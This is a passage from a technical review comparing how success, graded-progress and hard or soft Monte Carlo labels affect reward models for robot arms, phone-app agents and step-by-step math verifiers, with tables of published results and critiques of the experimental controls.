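A rubric does not depend on elapsed time, because the grader judges only the final scene. With the five-level scale of Lee and colleagues, most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the robot missed a major requirement (level 3) or a minor one (level 4). Under their rule, the right object in the right place earns a 4 even if there is a secondary fault, such as a small error in orientation or a gripper that has not let go.

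A few centimetres can change the score of a robot that never lets go of the cup. The attempt gets at most a 3 if the robot holds the cup above the drawer, because the cup is not inside, but it can get a 4 if the robot lowers the cup into the drawer. The rubric also scores only the final scene, so a robot that knocked the cup over twice gets the same score as one that moved it cleanly if their final scenes match.

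### Why failures are hard to label

Most of these methods need successful runs, and the large collections of robot data consist mainly of successes. Lee and colleagues drew mainly on Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and gave every episode they took from it the top score of 5. A model trained only on those episodes could do well by always answering 5.

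The attempts a reward model scores in use look very different. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) assembled 72,592 real-robot recordings, largely from tests of robot policies. Of these, 46,958 were failures and only 17,929 were successes without a stall or setback.

Time labels don't measure progress in failed attempts. In the cup attempt, t/T would label the final frame 1 even though the cup is lying on the counter. Labelling every frame 0 would ignore the progress made by opening the drawer. Chen and colleagues dropped any run that contained a mistake, and Liang and colleagues left the progress label of ungraded failures blank. Either way, the progress labels come almost entirely from robots that are doing well, which makes them the wrong training data for a model that has to recognise failure.

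### Making failures out of successes

Lee and colleagues turn successful videos into failures by cutting them short or by keeping the whole video and changing the instruction. For example, they cut a video of a robot putting a cup in a drawer so that it ends with the cup in mid-air. A full video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove".

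Language models do most of this work. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes the video and plans instructions against which the video would score 1, 2, 3 and 4. A second model writes the instructions, and GPT-5 mini rejects any set that doesn't fit the rubric. GPT-5 mini also checks the shortened videos in the same way.

To measure the benefit, Lee and colleagues trained the same model on three versions of the data. The error is the average distance from the correct level on the five-level scale.

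| Training data | Error on the whole test set | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The artificial failures cut the overall error by more than 40 percent but made no real difference on RoboArena, a set of tests in which robots failed on their own and people scored the results. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the training data already included RoboArena failures, all from one type of robot, and the artificial failures helped with other types. That is plausible, but the rest of the test set comes from successful demonstrations that were shortened and relabelled in the same way as the artificial failures, so part of the gain may come from practice on the same kind of example. The results do not show that artificial failures help a model judge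 natural failures on a robot it has not seen fail.

There is a reason to doubt it. In a shortened or relabelled video the robot still moves competently, and nothing slips.

Some researchers reverse videos to try to show progress being lost. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues play part of a demonstration forwards and then backwards, with labels that rise and then fall. Tan and colleagues get negative labels in a similar way, by sometimes taking the "before" image from later in a demonstration than the "after" image. But a reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the robot carefully putting it down, whereas a dropped cup falls, perhaps rolls, and ends up somewhere it never was in the demonstration. Nie and colleagues object that reversed or repeated frames cannot contain a failure state that the original video lacked. Zhang and colleagues add that implausible artificial failures may give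 a model artefacts to exploit. For instance, it could learn that backward motion means failure, and then miss failures in which everything moves forward.

### Using failures without grading them

A failed run doesn't need a progress label if the model only has to learn that the run was worse than a successful one. *SPUR* uses failed runs this way, combining comparisons between videos with progress labels on successful and reversed videos. Robometer applies the idea on a much larger scale.

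Its training set has 1,059,370 recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. About 80 percent come from collections of expert demonstrations and 13 percent from collections of mixed quality, which include most of the failures. Nearly three quarters of the mixed-quality recordings are simulated.

Liang and colleagues build the comparisons automatically. They pair an expert demonstration with a failed attempt at the same task and label the demonstration as better. They also pair videos of two different tasks under one instruction, label the video that matches the instruction as better, and give the other a progress label of 0 throughout. They make more pairs from forward and reversed versions of the same video. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

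They then tested what each part contributed. One set of models learned from 1,709 simulated demonstrations and was tested on unseen simulated tasks. Another set learned from the full dataset, with or without its failures, and was tested on new real-world scenes. The ranking score in the table is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs the model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. The gap is the average difference between the final scores of successes and failures, on a scale from 0 to 1.

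| Training | Ranking, simulated | Gap, simulated | Ranking, real | Gap, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Plus comparisons, without failed runs | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Plus failed runs | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Comparisons helped even when the data contained no failed runs, and adding real failures helped further. In the simulated case, some of the gain in the last row may come from having more data, because Liang and colleagues added 1,929 failed runs to the 1,709 successes.

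On successful real-world videos, the correlation between the model's score and the elapsed time hardly changed with the training labels. It was 0.93 with progress labels only, 0.95 with comparisons and 0.94 with everything. The model trained on progress labels alone therefore followed successful runs closely, yet it gave failures a final score only 0.08 lower than successes. Anyone who tests a progress model only on successful demonstrations will miss this problem.

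Comparing whole runs still doesn't show when things went wrong. Nie and colleagues have annotators mark where in a run the robot stalls, loses something it had achieved, or recovers. If the robot drops a cup, annotators don't have to decide whether progress is now 0.2 or 0.3. They record only that progress is lower than it was just before the drop and lower than it is after the robot picks the cup up again. The loss penalises the model unless it scores the dropped cup below both of those moments by some margin. Ordinary time labels on clean successes set the scale of the scores.

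Policies trained on the resulting scores in four simulated tasks had a success rate, averaged over training, of 19.6 percent with time labels alone, 19.4 percent with comparisons of whole runs added and 36.7 percent with event labels added. This experiment and Robometer's measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Robometer's comparisons improved the ranking of finished runs, while a policy that learns from step-by-step rewards needs scores that identify which step set the task back. This experiment was also small, with only four tasks.

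Event labels do not work without the scale that time labels provide. When Nie and colleagues continued training on event labels alone, the model's scores satisfied 59 percent of the marked relations, compared with 42 percent for time labels alone. But the scores typically varied by only 0.002 within a run, which made them nearly useless as a reward. With both kinds of label, the scores satisfied 54 percent of the relations and varied by 0.51.

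### Do graders agree?

Lee and colleagues chose five levels over a continuous scale partly because they say people can grade them more consistently, but they did not measure that consistency. One person checked each example in the test set while seeing the proposed score and GPT-5 mini's reasoning, and Lee and colleagues discarded any example that the person rejected. That is a reasonable way to get a clean test set, but it doesn't show how often two people would independently choose the same level. Seeing a score and an argument for it probably also makes a checker more likely to accept the score.

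When models are used as graders, their scores differ from the verified labels by an average of 0.69 levels for GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for the larger GPT-5. GPT-5 mini's lower error is hard to interpret because it had helped make and check many of the labels. On RoboArena, where people gave the original scores, the errors were 0.86 and 1.03, respectively. In the *ProgRM* experiments, letting Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason before answering reduced its average error in estimating progress in the phone app from 0.64 to 0.18.

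The best data on agreement between annotators concern what kind of event occurred, which is easier to judge than how much progress was made. For 8,146 RoboArena runs, Nie and colleagues obtained one annotation from a language model and another from a person who had not seen the model's. The two chose the same main category in 87.6 percent of runs. A third annotator reviewed 1,370 runs where the category, the timing or some other detail was in dispute, and agreed with the person in 1,079 of them and the model in 230. Of 800 runs on which the first two had agreed, 26 still needed correction. About 90 percent of all the runs were failures, so some of the agreement would arise by chance, but the review suggests that human annotations are worth paying for. The person and the model disagreed about the main category in about one run in eight, and people and models presumably disagree more often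 about whether a run deserves a 2 or a 3.

### The price of a success label

Success labels avoid most of this work. A person can usually label a run by looking at the final scene, a second person can check the label just as quickly, and many test environments generate it automatically. Nobody has to weight stages or extract recipes, and failed runs are as easy to label as successful ones.

A success label needs an agreed threshold. A robot that lowers the cup into the drawer but keeps hold of it scores a 4 under the rubric. One team may call this a success because the cup is in the drawer, and another a failure because the robot can't close the drawer with its gripper inside. A team that records the 4 can decide later whether 4 counts as success, while a team that records only a 0 has to watch the video again. With time labels, the decision can't wait, because somebody has to apply the same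 threshold to choose the frame at which the robot finished the task before computing t/T.

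## Experiments that swap the labels for robots and computer-use agents

Lee and colleagues came closest to changing only the label, in simulated experiments that they ran before settling on five levels for their dataset.

### One network, three kinds of label

They used three tasks from Robomimic, a simulated test suite for robot arms. In Lift the arm picks up a block, in Can it moves a can into the right container, and in Square it fits a square nut onto a peg. The simulator supplied three kinds of label for each episode:

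- success, as 0 or 1
- continuous progress, from 0 to 1
- the same progress cut into five levels

For each type of label, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that takes in images and text, to predict the label from a video of the whole episode. They then used the prediction as the reward for a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. This policy turns random noise into movements, and reinforcement learning improves it by changing the noise. For comparison, they also trained policies on the simulator's own success signal. They ran each version three times.

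Policies trained on either kind of predicted progress did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, but policies trained on predicted success did much worse.

The learned success reward must have trained a worse policy because of errors in learning to predict success. The true reward was also 0 or 1, and that one bit per episode was enough to train a good policy. The learned reward differed from it only in its mistakes. This rules out sparsity, which people often use to explain the advantage of progress labels: a success reward is almost always 0 at first, so the policy has little to learn from. The size of the reward doesn't explain the gap either, since continuous progress also ranges from 0 to 1.

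Continuous and five-level labels performed about equally well, which fits the earlier calculation that five levels kept 90 percent of the information in a continuous measurement.

The experiment covers only three short tasks. The paper does not give the error rate of the success model or the share of its training episodes that succeeded. It also does not say whether each of the three runs had its own reward model. If they shared one, a single badly trained success model could have worsened the results of all three. Because the paper does not specify the loss for each label type, the result is evidence about labels but not about losses.

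### Why mistakes about success are expensive

Suppose a success model rewards a share t of the successes and a share f of the failures. A policy that succeeds with probability s then earns an average reward of

st + (1 − s)f = f + s(t − f).

If the mistakes are random, a better policy still earns more reward whenever t is greater than f. But the signal can be very noisy when successes are rare. Suppose a model has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, which sounds decent, and the policy succeeds 5 percent of the time, as the real arm did at first with the toy monkey. Out of 100 attempts, the model rewards 4.5 successes and 9.5 failures on average, so about two thirds of the rewards go to failures.

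If a five-level model scores a near miss as 5 instead of 4, its reward is off by a quarter of the range, while a success model that accepts the same near miss is off by the whole range. Progress labels also give the model information during training about how far each failure got. Both explanations are plausible, but the Robomimic experiment tests neither.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that false positives cause the harm. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, they used Qwen3-VL, a later model in the same family, as a success detector without training it. On clips cut from demonstrations of the Can task, the detector recognised every success but accepted 26 percent of the unfinished attempts. They then had another copy of the model rewrite the instruction repeatedly, using three demonstrations, and kept the version with the fewest false positives. The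 new instruction requires the can to sit stably in its compartment and the gripper to have let go. It removed the false positives on those clips, but the detector then recognised only 69 percent of the successes.

Policies trained with the new instruction did clearly better, even though t − f fell from 0.74 to 0.69, which by the formula should have made the reward slightly less useful. The formula assumes that the detector's mistakes are random, and these weren't. The original detector tended to report success as soon as the robot picked up the can, and a policy can easily learn to pick up the can every time. Missing some real successes slows learning but doesn't train the policy to stop halfway.

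When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, a learned success reward that used the rewritten instruction trained policies about as well as a hand-written success test did. The Robomimic result is therefore better read as evidence that a success model can easily go wrong than as proof that success is a bad target.

### Turning a graded score into a binary one

A team that already has a graded reward model could also convert its scores to 0 or 1 before giving them to the policy. Gumbsch and colleagues tried this with the finished five-level reward model of Lee and colleagues on MetaWorld, a different set of simulated tasks. They had first rescaled the model's scores to a range from 0 to 1, and it had failed to produce a useful policy on any of the four tasks they tried. They then converted the scores to 0 or 1 to check whether the rescaling was to blame.

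Gumbsch and colleagues compared three versions on two tasks, pushing a mug under a coffee machine and closing a box, with five runs each. The first used the raw scores, the second used the rescaled scores, and the third counted scores of 4 and 5 as success and all others as failure. None led to consistent success. They concluded that the rescaling was probably not the main problem, and suspected that a model trained on videos of real robots had not transferred well to their simulator.

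We can learn very little from this about which format is better. If the scores are wrong, converting them to another format won't correct them, and we can't rank three versions that all fail. The versions also had different disadvantages. The policy's stored demonstrations had rewards of 0 and 1, so under raw scoring the worst possible attempt, with a score of 1, received the same reward as a successful demonstration. The binary version suited the algorithm, which was designed for binary rewards, but that version also counted every attempt with one minor fault as a success.

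The same conversion would be much more informative on Robomimic, where the graded model worked. Progress labels could have helped there by teaching the reward model more about each video or by giving the policy partial credit. A team could test which by training a reward model on five levels and then rewarding the policy only for the top one. If the policy still learned well, the benefit would come from the reward model's training; otherwise, partial credit would be the likelier explanation.

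### A second swap, with a smaller gap

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, ran a similar comparison in another simulator, ManiSkill3. They trained one copy of Qwen3-VL to estimate progress in increments of 0.1, another to classify whether the task was complete, and a third to pick which of two frames was closer to the goal. All the labels came from the timing of frames in demonstrations. Each copy then supplied rewards during a policy's attempts, with a new score every ten steps. They also tested the same three kinds of reward from Qwen3-VL without this training.

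| Reward | Success rate, untrained reward model | Success rate, trained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 54.4% | 58.9% |
| Completion | 57.6% | 57.0% |
| Comparison of two frames | 53.3% | 56.6% |

The policy started at 55.6 percent, and training on the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7 percent, which leaves only about five points in which the reward models could differ. After training, the progress reward beat the completion reward by about two points, roughly the standard deviation across five repeated evaluations. Each figure also comes from a single trained policy, so the repeated evaluations don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

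With the untrained model, completion was ahead by more than three points, so which kind of reward was better depended on the model behind it. Training lowered the progress model's average error from 0.38 to 0.30, but raised the completion model's accuracy only from 69.2 to 69.4 percent. This could mean that success is harder to learn, as on Robomimic. But Wu and colleagues also trained the progress model more heavily, updating the part of the network that processes images and supplying written reasoning along with the labels. They did neither for the completion model, so the two models differed in training method as well as label.

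Adding all three rewards gave 55.3 percent, slightly below the starting policy. Summing a progress score and a success score is apparently not a safe way to avoid choosing between them.

### When the success signal is exact

Sparse rewards can slow a policy's learning, although sparsity doesn't explain the Robomimic gap. Nie and colleagues trained policies on an exact success reward, with and without changes in predicted progress added to it. Across 40 simulated tasks, adding progress raised the average success rate by 18 percentage points for the same amount of training. On three precise insertion tasks with real robots, 30 minutes of training gave a success rate of 60.0 percent with the progress reward and 23.3 percent without it. On three easier manipulation tasks, the rates were 90.0 and 66.7 percent.

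The two findings are compatible. In the Robomimic experiments, each episode received one score for the whole video, so the progress label did not indicate which movement had helped. In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, the policy received a progress reward during the attempt, which was added to the success reward. A policy can therefore learn well from an exact success label on some tasks and still benefit from step-by-step progress on others.

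The improvement also depended on the quality of the progress model. With the same 30 minutes on the insertion tasks, Robometer's progress scores gave 37.8 percent, which is better than the exact success reward alone, but they produced well under half of the improvement.

### Do more accurate scores train better policies?

Lee and colleagues also used Robomimic to test whether a reward model's accuracy on stored videos predicts how well it trains a policy. They tested the original model, before any fine-tuning, and versions of the five-level model saved at several points during its training. They measured each version's average error on held-out episodes, then used that version to train policies on all three tasks until the policies stopped improving. Accuracy and policy success had a correlation of 0.83, so a linear fit would account for about 69 percent of the variation in success.

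This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare reward models without training a robot each time, but it supports only a narrow conclusion. Most of the versions were successive stages of the same kind of training, and more training tends to improve many things at once. Including an untrained model also adds an extreme point, which can raise a correlation by itself. Every version predicted five levels, so the correlation doesn't show whether a success model of a given accuracy would do better or worse than a progress model.

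Average error also gives equal weight to mistakes of the same size. Scoring a near miss as 5 instead of 4 counts the same as scoring a hopeless attempt as 1 instead of 2, although only the first mistake rewards the policy as if it had finished the task.

Results on real robots are consistent with the correlation, but they compare only two models. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had an average error of 0.91 levels on Lee and colleagues' test set, compared with 0.67 for their own model. The real arm reached success rates of 10 percent on the monkey task and 45 percent on the drawer task when trained with Gemini's rewards, compared with 50 and 80 percent when trained with rewards from Lee and colleagues' model.

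Accuracy has been a less reliable guide outside the original setting. The model of Lee and colleagues had the lowest average error of the 22 they tested, but its error on individual data sources ranged from 0.10 to 1.39 levels. In the ManiSkill3 experiments of Wu and colleagues, the policy's result fell from 55.6 percent to 53.4 percent with this model and rose to 57.4 percent with Robometer. The model was not built for quite this use, since Lee and colleagues trained it to score complete episodes and Wu and colleagues asked for a score every ten steps. Still, a team would be unwise to choose a reward model by its average benchmark error without testing it on the team's own robot and camera.

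### Phone agents: small differences in the policies

*ProgRM* provides the closest comparison for computer-use agents, which are language models that operate software by tapping, typing and scrolling. It uses 427 training tasks and 150 test tasks in the phone app of WikiHow, a site of instructional articles. The agents and reward models all started from the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

*ProgRM* compares three reward models. One is an outcome model trained on the final success or failure of each run. The other two were trained with binary cross-entropy on step-by-step progress labels, which came from recipes for one model and milestones for the other. For these two, the agent's reward was the gain in predicted progress.

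Before reinforcement learning, each agent learned to imitate successful runs. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks solved.

| Training | Moving between pages (59 tasks) | Acting on an article (51 tasks) | Answering questions (40 tasks) | All 150 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 37 | 43 | 4 | 84 (56.00%) |
| Outcome model | 43 | 40 | 5 | 88 (58.67%) |
| Progress from recipes | 41 | 42 | 6 | 89 (59.33%) |
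| Progress from milestones | 43 | 45 | 5 | 93 (62.00%) |

Agents trained with automatic progress labels solved one more task than those trained with the outcome model, and agents trained with milestone labels solved five more. With 150 tasks and a success rate near 60 percent, the standard error of each rate is about four percentage points, or six tasks. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because the agents attempted the same tasks, but *ProgRM* reports no repeated training runs. The results are therefore only weak evidence that milestone labels work better than the outcome model, and no evidence that automatic progress labels do.

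The whole advantage of milestone labels over the outcome model comes from tasks such as bookmarking or rating an article. The agent trained with the outcome model did worse on these tasks than it had after imitation alone. In some of its new failures, it did the opposite of what the instruction asked, such as giving an article a thumbs-down instead of a thumbs-up. The outcome model and the recipe model sometimes gave these runs high scores. This makes sense for the recipe model, because an agent that finds the right article and presses the wrong button has done nearly everything in the recipe.

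Progress rewards also seem to have changed how the agents failed. Runs in which the agent repeated useless actions became less common, and the drop was largest for agents trained on progress, as one would expect if an action that makes no progress gets no reward.

Other training choices mattered at least as much as the label. When the researchers trained the milestone version for about 30,000 steps instead of 20,000, it solved 101 tasks. They did not give the outcome model the longer training, so its result of 88 isn't comparable with 101. When they rewarded each action for progress over the last three steps instead of one, the milestone version solved 81, fewer than imitation alone. GUI-R1, which rewards an action for matching a recorded successful run and needs no reward model, solved 87.

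### Large differences in the reward models

The reward models differed far more than the agents did. *ProgRM* compares their predictions of success with the environment's record, again on 150 runs each.

| Reward model | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures rejected | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 81 | 7 | 29 | 33 (22.00%) |
| Progress from recipes | 86 | 3 | 50 | 11 (7.33%) |
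| Progress from milestones | 86 | 7 | 55 | 2 (1.33%) |

The percentages are shares of all runs. The differences are larger among failed runs alone, where the outcome model accepted 53 percent, the recipe model 18 percent and the milestone model 4 percent.

The threshold that turns a progress score into a success verdict is unlikely to explain the difference in false positives by itself. A strict threshold would reduce false positives, but it would normally also reject more real successes, and neither progress model rejected more of them than the outcome model did.

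A bigger problem with the comparison is that each reward model apparently judged the runs of the agent it had helped to train. The successes in the three rows add up to 88, 89 and 93, exactly the numbers of tasks that the three trained agents solved. Reinforcement learning pushes an agent towards whatever its reward model scores highly, so the outcome model's runs may have included more of the failures that it mistakes for successes. The 33 false positives are therefore a realistic measure of what happens during training, but isolating how much the label improved the reward model would require all three models to judge the same runs.

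A reward model that accepts half of all failures trained an agent almost as good as the others, which is a little surprising. Training was fairly short and included a penalty for moving too far from the starting agent, which may have limited the damage. Differences were also hard to detect on the question-answering tasks, because none of these agents solved more than six of the 40.

Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that a better policy does not by itself show that a reward model measures progress faithfully. The *ProgRM* results suggest that the reverse inference is also risky, since a more accurate reward model may not lead to a much better policy. *StainFlow* (2026), which presents another reward method for computer-use agents, argues that such reward models should be judged by whether they improve training, data filtering and the final agent. In *ProgRM*, the large gain in accuracy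 came with between one and five more tasks completed by the trained agent.

### What else changed besides the label

The outcome model also had much less to learn from. Its training set contained 7,175 runs with one label each, while the progress models trained on 113,270 individual steps. All three models used batches of 128 examples and went through their data three times. If a run counts as one example for the outcome model, it received about 170 updates, compared with about 2,650 for each progress model. A model with so few updates might accept too many failures regardless of what its labels meant.

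Milestones add information as well as granularity, because someone has already specified which events matter. An outcome model has to learn from success and failure alone that opening the right article matters and scrolling does not. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) notes that most clicks and text entries have no comparable automatic signal, because their value depends on what changes on the screen and what the agent does next. The four-task advantage of milestones over recipes therefore partly reflects the value of expert knowledge.

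WikiHow may also suit progress labels unusually well, since many of its tasks follow the same route of searching, opening an article and pressing a button. *StainFlow* objects that methods like *ProgRM* can tie a task with several solutions to one definition of progress. An agent that edits a spreadsheet might reach the right result with a formula, a menu or a script. If the recipes contain only the menu, a correct run that uses a script will look like a failure until it finishes, and perhaps even afterwards. *ProgRM* leaves open whether its method would work as well in other software.

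The missing control is an outcome model trained on the same 113,270 steps, with each step labeled with its run's final result. It would have as many examples and updates as the progress models, but no information about partial success. A second model could keep the recipe labels and replace binary cross-entropy with squared error, which would test the loss separately. According to the paper, training a reward model takes about three hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and training an agent takes about 20 hours, so both controls would be feasible.

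## Step-by-step verifiers in mathematics: hard and soft labels

Continuing an attempt from any step is easy in mathematics, unlike in a phone simulator. A language model only needs to read the solution so far, and a program can check the final answer. Researchers have therefore produced millions of step labels without human annotators, and trained reward models on graded and binary versions of the same labels.

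### Making a Monte Carlo label

Suppose a car covers 60 km at 40 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h, and a model has to find its average speed. The correct answer is 48 km/h, because the car covers 120 km in 2.5 hours. The model's solution goes wrong at the third step.

To label a step, a program gives a language model the problem and the solution up to that step, has it finish the solution eight times, and counts the correct final answers. The soft label is the fraction of answers that are correct. The hard label, in its most common form, is 1 if at least one answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

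| Step | Correct answers out of eight | Soft label | Hard label | Is the step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outward trip takes 1.5 hours | 7 | 0.875 | 1 | Yes |
| The return trip takes 1 hour | 8 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The average speed is (40 + 60)/2 = 50 km/h | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| The answer is 50 km/h | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

After the third step, two of the eight continuations notice the mistake and recover, which is enough for a hard label of 1.

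A soft label is the average of eight success labels. Training on a soft label of 0.25 has the same effect as averaging the losses over eight copies of the step, two labeled 1 and six labeled 0. (With squared error the two losses differ by a constant, which doesn't affect training.) The soft label has the same target as a single success label, the chance that this model will finish correctly, but an eighth of the variance. The outcome model of Uesato and colleagues, which copies the final result to every step, amounts to the same method with one continuation.

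A model trained on hard labels instead learns to predict the probability that at least one of the eight continuations succeeds. If each succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. The table also shows a stricter hard label, which requires at least four successes.

| True success rate | Standard deviation of the soft label | Chance that any of eight succeeds | Chance that at least four succeed |
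|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 57% | 0.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 94% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 99.6% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The usual hard label roughly means that success is still possible. It hardly distinguishes a success rate of 0.3 from one of 0.9, and at 0.1 it is about equally likely to be positive or negative.

More continuations make a soft label more precise, but they also change the meaning of a hard label by making a 1 more likely for steps that rarely succeed. Going from eight continuations to 128 reduces the standard deviation of the soft label from 0.18 to 0.04 at a success rate of 0.5. For a step with a 1 percent success rate, the same increase raises the chance of a hard label of 1 from 8 to 72 percent. Because extra continuations take a lot of compute, Ma and colleagues distribute them unevenly. They start with six per step and add more,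 up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain.

### Hard and soft labels before filtering

In the best-known comparison, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team collected about 500,000 problems, sampled six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight continuations from every step. They dropped all steps after the first one with a hard label of 0. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the hard labels with cross-entropy and another on the soft labels with squared error. They trained a third on PRM800K, the human step judgements that Lightman and colleagues collected.

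They tested the models with best-of-8 selection on seven sets of problems and with ProcessBench, where a model reads a solution and must either locate the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on wrong solutions and on correct ones.

| Training labels and loss | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, cross-entropy | 65.5 | 40.2 |
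| Soft, squared error | 64.4 | 40.2 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Simply choosing the most common of the eight answers gave 66.2, so none of these reward models was worth using for best-of-8.

On ProcessBench, the two Monte Carlo models beat the human-labeled one on school problems, with scores of about 77 against 68. They fell far behind on olympiad problems, where the hard-label model accepted only 28 percent of the correct solutions and the human-labeled model accepted 87 percent. One would expect this when labels depend on a policy's success, because the policy often can't solve an olympiad problem even from a correct first step.

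The gap of 1.1 points in best-of-8 is hard to interpret because both the label and the loss changed. The way step scores were combined also complicates the comparison. In theory, hard and soft labels rank single steps in the same order, since 1 − (1 − p)⁸ rises whenever p does. But Zhang and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, and these products can rank solutions differently under the two labels.

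Suppose one solution has success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9 after its five steps, and another has 0.3 and 0.4 after its two. The first is the better choice, since it ends with a 90 percent chance of being right. But multiplying the probabilities ranks the second higher, with a product of 0.12 against 0.085. The hard-label formula raises all these probabilities to 0.94 or more, so the products become 0.94 for the first and 0.93 for the second, and the first ranks slightly higher. Multiplying success probabilities counts the early uncertainty again at every step, and hard labels greatly reduce this effect because they push the values close to 1.

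Zhang and colleagues identified this problem themselves. For models trained on Monte Carlo labels, using only the last step's score worked clearly better than multiplying the scores of all steps. For models trained on human or judge labels, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest one worked better. Some of the hard labels' advantage in the first comparison may therefore come from the multiplication.

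Two other studies kept the loss fixed. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with a separate output for future success, and used squared error for every version of its labels. Soft labels beat hard ones in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The average accuracy of the selected answers was 46.7 percent with soft labels, 46.4 with hard labels and 45.9 when they copied the final result to every step. The differences are small, but the ranking is what one would expect for an output meant to predict success.

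Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, used cross-entropy throughout and found a slight advantage for hard labels. They also derived a family of labels that lie between the two. If a fraction p of the continuations succeeds, the label is

(1/η) ln(1 − p + p e^η),

where η is a positive number that the team chooses. As η approaches 0, the label approaches p, the soft label. As η grows, the label approaches 1 for any p above 0, which is the hard label. With p = 0.25, it is 0.48 at η = 2 and 0.86 at η = 10.

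They tested the labels by using each reward model to select answers for fine-tuning a policy. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting policies on two test sets, GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems). Most standard deviations across repeated runs were between 0.3 and 0.5 points, and the largest was 0.8.

| Policy and test set | Soft | Hard | In between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GSM8K | 78.5 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
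| Mistral, MATH | 30.4 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 82.9 | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 42.8 | 43.8 | 44.7 |

The intermediate labels had an advantage because the researchers tried seven values of η but only one version each of the soft and hard labels, so the comparison between soft and hard is fairer. These reward models scored a solution by its lowest step, which preserves the order of the scores, so with unlimited data both labels should have selected the same answers. The difference must therefore come from learning with limited data. The researchers suggest that hard labels remove some of the sampling noise. This is plausible because a step with a success rate of 0.5 gets soft labels from about 0.3 to 0.7 but almost always gets a hard label of 1.

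### What filtering changed

The Qwen team got a stronger result after filtering their data. They had a larger language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, mark the first wrong step in each solution, and kept only the solutions where it agreed with the Monte Carlo labels on the location of the first error. This reduced 3 million examples to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels had performed about equally well before filtering, and both improved after it, but hard labels were then clearly better on best-of-8 and on ProcessBench.

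Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that future success is a poor proxy for the correctness of a step, an objection Xie and colleagues also raise. If many correct steps have soft labels below 1, the reward model has more trouble separating them from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues add that eight continuations give only a crude estimate of the success rate.

Their experiment with stricter hard labels supports the first explanation. On the unfiltered data, they raised the share of successful continuations a step needed for a label of 1, in increments of one eighth. Performance on both tests declined as the threshold rose. A correct step whose continuations succeed 30 percent of the time gets a 1 in 94 percent of cases if one success in eight is enough, but in only 19 percent if four are required.

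However, the filter favors hard labels. Consider a correct first step from which three of eight continuations succeed. Its hard label is 1, and the judge also labels it correct. After filtering, two different methods support the hard label. The soft label is still 0.375, which is the share of continuations that succeed and not an estimate of correctness. ProcessBench then tests correctness. The experiment therefore shows that filtered hard labels are a better guide to correctness than success rates are, but not that binary labels are better than graded ones in general.

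Unfiltered hard labels are often wrong. Xie and colleagues compared them with human judgements on part of PRM800K and found that only 61 to 67 percent were accurate, depending on the model that wrote the continuations. Using a bigger model did not solve the problem, as a general model with 32 billion parameters gave 63 percent, less than the roughly 66 percent from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion.

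Some wrong steps get a 1 because a continuation recovers from the error, as in the car problem. Some correct steps get a 0 because all eight continuations fail, which happens about two thirds of the time when each continuation has a 5 percent chance of success.

Zhang and colleagues also labeled the same 860,000 examples twice, once by Monte Carlo and once with the judge. The judge's labels gave a better ProcessBench score, 46.5 against 40.1, but a slightly worse best-of-8 score, 65.3 against 65.9. Best-of-8 counts only final answers, and a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so a team that needs only right answers may not benefit from more accurate step labels. Finding wrong steps and selecting right answers are still compatible to some extent, since the team's final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on filtered hard labels, scored 67.6 on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench.

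### Human labels with a middle level

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that regression is better when labels have more than two levels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with squared error on PRM800K, keeping all three of its labels (good, neutral and bad). The model scored 60.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for an existing classifier that started from the same model and used the same dataset.

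Another team had trained the classifier and had merged the "neutral" label with "good", so the comparison changed the labels as well as the loss. The amount of data may also have differed. The Qwen paper gives about 264,000 examples for this classifier, while Pisano and Navigli report about 350,000 for their version of PRM800K, although the two teams may have counted differently.

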